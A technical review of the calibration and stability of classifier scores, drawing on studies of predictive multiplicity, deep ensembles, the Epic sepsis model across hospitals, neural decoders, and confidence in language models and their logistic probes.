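| Data set | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
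| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For almost every person in the sleep apnea data, some alternative classifier would give a very different score, but no single one would change more than 1.2 percent of the scores by that much. Ambiguity measures the worst case for each person separately, so it doesn't predict how much retraining would change the scores.

The tolerance also matters a great deal. Near its minimum, the average loss rises with the square of the change in the weights. With x the person's features and H the Hessian of the average loss, the largest change in the person's pre-activation that the tolerance allows is about

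√(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x).

In the classical theory, the standard deviation of the same pre-activation across fresh training sets is √(xᵀH⁻¹x / n), so the viable range extends √(2εn) standard deviations in each direction. For a tolerance of ε = 0.01, this is 4.5 standard deviations with 1,000 examples and 14 with 10,000. The number grows because, at a fixed tolerance, more data shrinks the spread from retraining but not the viable range. Watson-Daniels and colleagues advise choosing a tolerance that reflects the uncertainty in the classifier's measured performance, which would make the tolerance smaller for larger data sets.

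The quantity xᵀH⁻¹x is largest for people whose features are unusual in the training data. This fits a troubling difference between groups in the rearrest data, where ambiguity was 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people. In simulations, too, a minority group's scores were more ambiguous than the majority's.

### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

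The experiments so far use disagreement as a warning about individual scores. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger claim that the disagreement rate of two training runs estimates their error rate without labels.

If two classifiers each misclassify a share e of the inputs, their disagreement rate could be anything from 0 to 2e. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds, varying settings such as width, depth and batch size. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate each time. The error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate for these pairs, and between 0.9 and 1 times for pairs trained on separate data. The two rates were approximately equal even for networks trained on only 2,000 images, which misclassified half or more of the test images.

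They explain the match by the condition from the theory for several learners, that the voting share is calibrated. For two classes, let q be this share, the fraction of all possible learners that predict class 1 for an input. Two randomly chosen learners disagree on it if one predicts class 1 and the other class 0, which has probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Now suppose q is calibrated, so that among inputs with voting share q, a fraction q have label 1. A random learner is wrong on such an input if it predicts 1 and the label is 0, or the reverse. The probability is again

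q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Averaging over all inputs makes the expected disagreement rate equal to the expected error rate.

The same derivation doesn't work if q is the average logistic score. Suppose every learner gives a group of inputs a score of 0.7, and 70 percent of those inputs have label 1. The scores are calibrated and the learners never disagree, but each learner is wrong on 30 percent of the group. The voting share is 1, which is badly calibrated.

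The disagreement rate understates the error rate whenever the labels are noisy. In Miller and Blume's simulation, logistic learners fitted with the exact solver on fresh samples of 5,000 misclassified 26 percent of patients. At most 12 percent of the pairs of learners disagreed in any risk group, so the disagreement rate was less than half the error rate. Learners fitted to the same data with different seeds never disagreed. Most of the errors came from chance in the outcomes, and every learner gets those cases wrong in the same way. Disagreement would therefore be a poor estimate of a medical risk model's error. It may have worked so well for Jiang and colleagues partly because the labels of photographs depend much less on chance.

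Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the result needs strong assumptions and invites circular arguments. The equality follows almost immediately from assuming that the voting share is calibrated, so a low disagreement rate can't also serve as evidence of calibration. Checking the assumption requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. They also found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased and when the test data came from a different distribution, which are the cases where an estimate without labels would be most useful.

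Jiang and colleagues had been cautious about this second case. They tested networks on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The equality held approximately for many combinations of training and test images, but failed for others, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. Without labels, a user can't tell whether the equality holds for their combination.

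### Averaging the learners and deep ensembles

Someone who has trained many learners to measure the spread can also average the learners' scores. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau compared the average of 200 bootstrap neural networks with a single ordinary network, and with a single network whose training loss penalised differences from the bootstrap networks' scores. On GUSTO-I, the ordinary network's scores differed from the bootstrap median by 0.059 on average, and the penalised network's by 0.019. The average of the 200 networks was the most stable, and all three had about the same AUROC.

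This comparison favours the two new methods, because both are designed to approximate the same bootstrap scores used to judge them. The ordinary network's distance may also reflect more than instability. By the paper's test, 87 percent of its scores on GUSTO-I differed significantly from the bootstrap median, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The ordinary network apparently differed systematically from the bootstrap networks.

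Averaging can also change a patient's score. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted logistic regression gave him 0.051, but the mean over bootstrap learners was 0.047, which would change his decision. They consider the mean more accurate because it accounts for the uncertainty in the weights.

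Averaging sigmoids should pull a low score up toward one half, but here the score went down. Bootstrap samples contain fewer distinct examples than the original data, which tends to make the fitted weights larger and push low scores lower, so some of the drop may come from the resampling. With a difference of 0.004, it would be more sensible to tell the patient that his risk is too close to his threshold to base the decision on the model.

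Neural networks don't need resampled data to produce different learners, because their losses have many minima. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan et al., 2016) proposed training several networks and using their combined output to measure uncertainty, as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods. Each network trains on the whole data set with its own random initial weights and its own order of examples, and the user averages the class probabilities (*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*, 2024). The 2016 paper found that five networks were much better than one, and that using more than ten added little.

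Summarising the experiments that followed, Jiang and colleagues report that single networks are usually overconfident, while averages of several tend to be well calibrated. This agrees with the theory, in which averaging scores moves them toward one half. They also report that averaging networks trained on the same data with different seeds usually works better than averaging networks trained on different samples.

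A deep ensemble takes several times as much computation to train and run as one of its members, so the fair comparison is with a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger network could match the ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness to changes in the data. They also found that disagreement between the members contributed little extra information about unfamiliar inputs, by every measure of diversity they tried. The members differed most on largely the same inputs where a larger network improved most over a small one.

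Dern and colleagues later reached a consistent theoretical result for regression, where the variance among learners measures how far each one is from an infinitely large model. Both results concern learners that share a training set. A larger network can replace the average of several seeds, but its score still doesn't measure how much that score would change if the network were trained on another sample of patients.

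## Observations of scores in use: hospitals, neural networks and language models

Most of the experiments so far tested classifiers on inputs from the same source as their training data. In practice, a classifier receives inputs that its makers didn't choose, and the people who rely on its score may care about a different label from the one it learned to predict. A score that was calibrated during development can then be wrong even on average.

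### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the first version was a penalised logistic regression. It scores each patient between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

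Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured only 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of them with sepsis, and judged the model poorly calibrated (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed two thirds of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 5 percent of the others.

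The disagreement with Epic is partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but calls its definition of sepsis, which relies on billing codes alone, "imprecise". This matters because a score can only be calibrated with respect to a particular label. A score fitted to billing codes estimates the chance that a patient is given a sepsis billing code. That estimate can be accurate even if the score is wrong about the chance that the patient has sepsis. Recalibration helps only if somebody collects the right labels.

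Wong and colleagues also question the choice of predictors. The first version used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score may rise only after the doctor has noticed the problem.

The time window also matters. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, again with a threshold of 6. Of the 7,183 visits with an alert, 31 percent involved sepsis at some point in the hospital stay, but in fewer than 8 percent did sepsis follow within six hours of the alert. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the sepsis came first. Because the probability of sepsis differs between the two periods, a score of 6 can be read as a percentage only if someone specifies the event and the time window.

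### The same weights in different hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first version from 11 sites and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12 percent of patients, had the lowest values.

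Overconfidence from estimating many weights with few examples can't explain these differences between hospitals. It mostly affects the length of the weight vector, which doesn't change AUROC, and a poorly estimated direction would be equally poor at every hospital. The hospitals must have differed in their patients, how they recorded data, or when doctors ordered tests.

Even a much simpler difference can spoil the calibration. Suppose patients with sepsis look the same in two hospitals, and so do patients without it, but the share of patients with sepsis is π₁ in the first hospital and π₂ in the second. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of sepsis for a patient with given features are then higher in the second hospital by

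log( π₂ / (1 − π₂) ) − log( π₁ / (1 − π₁) ).

Wong and colleagues found shares ranging from 1.8 to 6.4 percent across four health systems. These two shares differ by 1.32 in log-odds, so a score of 0.10 that is right in the system with the lowest share should be 0.29 in the system with the highest. The intercept in Platt scaling can correct this because the difference is the same for every patient. Adding a constant doesn't change how patients are ranked, however, so it can't improve an AUROC of 0.54.

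### A better model whose score still isn't a percentage

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which replaces logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hospitals can also adjust this version to their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters. The second version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

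For each health system, Wong and colleagues found the threshold at which the second version catches 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold | Sepsis among those above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

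Everyone in the group reached the threshold, so the last column would be at least that high if the scores were calibrated percentages. It is lower in all four health systems, though only slightly in Michigan. A doctor who read the score as a percentage would therefore overestimate the risk.

The thresholds also show that the same score means different things at different health systems, even though all four had adjusted the model to their own patients. The share of patients with sepsis doesn't explain this. Sepsis was more common in Michigan than at Emory, which by itself should make the scores higher, but Michigan's threshold was less than half of Emory's.

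Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) state in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score of the second version is "not an absolute probability". They tested the version without local adjustment on 31,951 hospital stays and compared two ways of evaluating it. The usual way uses one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The other way checks the predictions hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

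With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5 percent of the patients who reached a score of 25 had sepsis. With the hourly check, the AUROC was 0.62, and only about 4 percent of the alerts were followed by sepsis in time. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method, one score per stay, overstates the model's performance. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so their scores had little time to reach a high value by chance. Doctors see each alert as it comes, so the hourly figures are more relevant to deciding how to respond to one.

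### Neural networks since 2017

A neural network that classifies images usually ends in a logistic layer, or a softmax layer if there are more than two classes. This layer is a linear classifier whose features are the outputs of the earlier layers, so its score has the same form as a logistic regression score.

Guo and colleagues made the calibration of such scores a major research topic in 2017. In their best-known example, a network's average confidence was well above its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Many researchers came to expect newer, more accurate networks to be worse calibrated.

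In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found instead that the newest image classifiers they tested were among the best calibrated, especially those that don't use convolutions, the sliding filters on which earlier image networks relied. Differences in size and in the amount of earlier training didn't fully explain this, so the architecture seems to matter too. Making networks larger or more accurate therefore doesn't inevitably make them overconfident.

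Conventional networks trained in the usual way are still overconfident. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On 1,000 other photographs, the network's average confidence was 98.1 percent, but its accuracy was 92.4 percent. On the 10,000 official test images, its ECE was 0.049. This is a single training run, but with a test set this large, chance can explain only a small part of that ECE.

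The losses show how the overconfidence arises. At the end of training, the average logistic loss was 0.0068 on the training images, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.993 for the correct class, and 0.379 on the test images, which corresponds to 0.68. The network had nearly fit every training label, so scores near 0 and 1 were not penalized in training, as with separable data in logistic regression. The ECE of 0.049 is below the test error of 0.071, consistent with the bound that Carrell and colleagues observed.

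### Using the ranking without trusting the number

This network's confidence was much better as a ranking than as a probability. The network misclassified only 8 of the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence, but 700 of the other 5,000.

Gogulapati shows how to use such a ranking without treating any score as a probability. For each confidence threshold in a fixed list, the method counts the errors among the labelled images above the threshold and computes an upper limit for the true error rate, allowing for chance and for the number of thresholds tried. It then picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this limit below a target, such as 5 percent.

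With 1,000 labelled images and a target error rate of 5 percent, the threshold accepted 85 percent of the test images, and 2.1 percent of those were misclassified. With 250 labelled images, the limits were wider and the method accepted 71 percent. The guarantee covers the error rate of the accepted group as a whole, not the chance of error for one image, and it assumes that new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

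Gogulapati also tried to improve the ranking by adding the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. A small logistic regression combined this distance with two measures of confidence to predict whether the network was wrong. Adding the distance lowered the ECE of the predicted error probabilities from 0.026 to 0.019 but also lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.924 to 0.881, so choosing by ECE alone would favor the score that is worse at finding mistakes. The loss in AUROC is too large to be noise, though the difference in ECE could be.

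### Hundreds of millions of labels for one kind of logit

A few thousand images produce too few errors at a score of 0.999 to show whether that score is right. Simulations can supply as many labels as needed. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (Dentelski, 2026) uses simulations to test neural networks that correct errors in quantum computers.

A quantum computer protects one bit of information by spreading it over many fragile components. Detectors pick up evidence of errors, and a program called a decoder infers from the pattern of detections whether the protected bit has flipped. The decoder in this study is a neural network trained with the logistic loss. It outputs a single logit, whose sign gives the decision and whose magnitude gives the confidence. Dentelski tested it in eight configurations, which differ in code size and number of measurement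 rounds, with 100 million simulated runs each.

For each configuration, Dentelski used scores between 0.909 and 0.999 to fit a slope that multiplies the logit to match the observed error rates. This is temperature scaling, with the slope equal to 1/T. The slopes ranged from 0.920 to 1.035, and seven of the eight were below 1, which means the networks were slightly overconfident. With a slope of 0.92, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a frequency of 0.986, and a score of 0.999 to 0.998.

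So the logit of a trained network can be close to the right scale without correction. The setting was favourable, however, because the networks received fresh simulated examples throughout training and couldn't memorise a fixed training set as the image classifier could. In the car-and-truck experiment of Carrell and colleagues, the network trained on fresh images also stayed well calibrated.

The remaining overconfidence probably comes in part from a mismatch between training and test data. The training examples were an even mixture of five noise levels, and the network wasn't told which level applied. The main tests used the highest level. At lower noise, the same detector pattern usually leaves less doubt about what happened, so a probability that is right for the mixture is too confident for the highest level.

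### Checking the probability of each input

For the smallest code, Dentelski could also test whether the score is right for individual inputs. This code has only 24 detectors, so a computer can calculate the exact probability of a flip for every possible pattern. The true probability is rarely known outside artificial classification problems.

Dentelski measured how much each decoder's expected logistic loss exceeds that of the true probabilities, in thousandths of a bit per run. The network's excess was 2.2, and the best single temperature reduced it to 0.8. Measured against the correct probabilities for the training mixture, the uncorrected network's excess was 0.7, so it had come very close to learning the probabilities of the data it trained on.

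For comparison, a conventional decoder finds the most likely explanation for each of the two possible outcomes and uses the difference between their log-probabilities as its confidence. Its excess loss was 17.0, and the best rescaling reduced this only to 16.8. The overall scale was almost right, with a best slope of 1.04, but the probabilities of individual patterns were wrong in ways that rescaling could not correct. A slope close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that the scores for individual inputs are accurate.

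The order reversed for larger codes, where the conventional decoder did better than the network. For the largest code, the total loss was 12.7 for the conventional decoder and 17.0 for the network. The true probabilities are too hard to compute for that code, but this comparison doesn't require them, because the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for both decoders and cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The network's excellent result on the smallest code therefore doesn't carry over to problems where it has much more to learn.

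### Token probabilities in language models

A language model can give several kinds of confidence score, which shouldn't be confused. One can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, ask it to state its confidence, or train a separate classifier on its internal activations.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last layer multiplies the activation vector h by one weight vector per token, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, one can keep only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and rescale them so that they add up to 1. If u_yes and u_no are the weight vectors of the two tokens, the rescaled probability of "Yes" is

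σ( (u_yes − u_no) · h ).

This is exactly a logistic score, with u_yes − u_no as the weights and h as the features. But the earlier theory doesn't predict its calibration, because that theory assumes fixed features and weights fitted to labelled examples of the task. Here the model learned the weights and features together, by training to predict the next token in vast amounts of text.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) compared nine language models on up to three sets of yes-or-no questions. Only two, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, gave access to token probabilities. Depending on the model and the questions, 65 to 94 percent of their answers had a confidence above 0.99. A calibrated model with 94 percent of its answers above 0.99 would be right at least 96 percent of the time, but neither model was right on more than 93 percent of any set.

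The best temperatures for these scores ranged from 1.9 to 6.8. A temperature of 1.9 lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.92, and one of 6.8 lowers it to 0.66. The raw token probability can therefore be far too extreme, and the best temperature varies too much to carry over from one model or task to another. All nine models in the study are small or older, so these temperatures may not apply to the strongest current models.

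### Confidence stated in words

When a user asks a language model how sure it is, the model writes a number such as 0.95 as part of its generated text. Token probabilities determine which digits it writes, but the number itself isn't the sigmoid of a weighted sum, so none of the theory for linear classifiers applies to it.

Sun and colleagues point out that people evaluating a model's stated confidence often mistake it for the probability of "yes", even when the model answered "no". The confidence refers to the answer the model chose, so a "no" with a confidence of 0.95 means that the probability of "yes" is 0.05. Somebody who compares 0.95 with the frequency of "yes" will conclude that the model is badly calibrated even if it isn't.

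After this conversion, the stated confidence often separated the two classes well, but it took very few values. Across the 25 combinations of model and questions, it had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6, and typically 58 percent of the answers shared the most common level. If more than half of the answers have a confidence of 0.95, for example, a user can't set a threshold that accepts only the safest quarter.

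Asking for more decimal places made the scores worse at separating the classes in all six combinations where Sun and colleagues requested three decimals. In one case, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, fell from 0.94 to 0.58, which is lower than random scores would achieve on those questions. The extra digits apparently carried no information about the model's uncertainty.

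Sun and colleagues also built a score from ten questions about each input, such as whether one sentence implies another. They combined the answers with a penalised logistic regression and corrected the result with temperature scaling. This is an ordinary logistic score, fitted with about 50 examples per feature, so under the theory it should be only mildly overconfident. Its ECE was lower than that of the stated confidence in 15 of the 25 combinations. In one of these, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE was 0.094, compared with 0.174 for the stated confidence.

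These calibration figures are rough because each test set had at most 300 questions. With so few, even perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.06 in ten bins. The result in 15 of 25 combinations is also close to what two equally good methods would produce.

Two examples from the study show how little one can learn about a single input from its score. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence implied a probability of 0.85 for both. The ten answers were similar too, and the logistic regression lowered the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.13. Lowering the probability was right for the first example, which had label 0, and wrong for the second, which had label 1.

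### Logistic probes on internal activations

The linear theory matches the third method, probing, much more closely. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is sarcastic, from the activations inside a language model. The language model doesn't change, so the features are fixed, and there are often about as many features as labelled examples, which is the proportional regime.

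In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on every layer of six language models, using six sets of labelled texts and a squared-length penalty. The training data were often nearly separable, so the penalty was important. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty for each layer by the probe's accuracy on held-out texts. In the best layer, the probes classified 87 percent of new texts correctly on average.

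Gao and colleagues then tested whether the theory predicts accuracy on real activations. In the theory, if the signal strength and the penalty are fixed, accuracy depends only on the ratio of examples to features. They varied the number of training examples in 12 settings and compared the measured accuracy with a prediction based on this ratio. The median correlation was 0.90. They report the best result over a range of penalties, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it would for a penalty chosen in advance. Still, the theory captures the trend even though activations are correlated and not normally distributed.

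This supports the theory only for accuracy, not for calibration. In the models that Clarté and colleagues analysed, a penalty chosen by accuracy usually left the classifier overconfident. Probes chosen by accuracy may well be overconfident too, so anyone who wants to read a probe's score as a probability should first check it on held-out labels.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much the probe's direction changes with the training data. They refitted the probe 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the examples. In the median setting, the average cosine between two of the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for probes with a fixed penalty. If the features were independent and had equal variance, two probes would disagree on 14 percent of inputs at a cosine of 0.90 and on 20 percent at 0.81.

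In the theory, the cosine between two probes trained on independent data sets is approximately cos²θ, where θ is the angle between each probe and the true weights. A cosine of 0.90 would make θ about 18 degrees. But any two of the refitted probes share about 80 percent of their examples, and therefore many of the same errors, so the true angle is probably larger. Resampling can underestimate the spread across new data sets for the same reason.

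### Pushing an input along the weight vector

Probes also make it easy to see how a linear score behaves on unusual inputs. If we move an input x by a distance t in the direction of the weight vector w, the pre-activation becomes

z + t|w|.

It grows without limit, so the score approaches 1 whatever the input was and whatever its label is. To reach a chosen score p, one needs a distance of

t = (logit(p) − z) / |w|.

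For a probe with |w| = 1, moving an input a distance of 11.2 is enough to raise its score from 0.12 (z = −2) to 0.9999.

Gao and colleagues deliberately change a language model's activations along the probe's weight vector to influence the text it writes, a technique called steering. They chose the distance so that the probe's score would be at least 0.9999, or at most 0.0001 for the opposite effect, and the score reached its target in every case they evaluated. Because they altered the activations to produce an extreme score, that score isn't independent evidence that the text has the property the probe detects. They therefore used a separate evaluation to judge the text itself.

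In 17 to 46 percent of the cases, depending on the property and the direction, the score was already beyond the target before any steering. This suggests that these probes, including probes for hate speech that are right only about three quarters of the time, often give extreme scores to ordinary inputs. It isn't a measurement of calibration, because it doesn't compare the scores with labels.

Even if the true log-odds stay linear however far an input is from the training data, moving the input along the fitted weights w makes the score too extreme. In the earlier illustration, the true weights have length 2, the fitted weights have length 3 and the cosine between them is 0.8. If an input starts where both pre-activations are 0 and moves by 3 along the fitted weights, the fitted pre-activation rises to 9 and the true one to 4.8. The score then corresponds to about one error in 8,000, while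 the true rate is about one in 120.

Moving the input at right angles to w doesn't change the score, even when the true probability changes. If the same input moves by 3 in the perpendicular direction closest to the true weights, the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.97, but the score stays at 0.5. A linear score therefore doesn't show whether an input is unlike the training data, and it can be extreme even for a meaningless input.

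### Gradual changes in the data

The whole distribution of real inputs can change a little, as when a camera gets dirty or a hospital admits sicker patients. Such changes are more common than movement exactly along a weight vector, which is rare in real inputs.

Researchers imitate such changes by adding blur, noise or other damage to test images. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods on data shifted in this and other ways. Recalibration with undamaged data was not enough once the inputs changed, while methods that average several models did surprisingly well. Minderer and colleagues later found that calibration worsens less under such changes in recent architectures than in older ones.

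Dentelski's simulations are a cleaner test because only the noise level changes. As the noise increased from 0.3 to 0.5 percent, which is within the training range, the networks' calibration slope fell, most strongly for the smaller codes. A temperature fitted at one noise level would therefore leave the scores overconfident at higher levels and underconfident at lower ones.

The conventional decoder's slope also changed with the noise, although it received the correct noise level each time, so the training mixture can't be the only cause. Dentelski suggests retraining the networks with the noise level as an additional input, which would show how much of the change in their calibration comes from the lack of this input.
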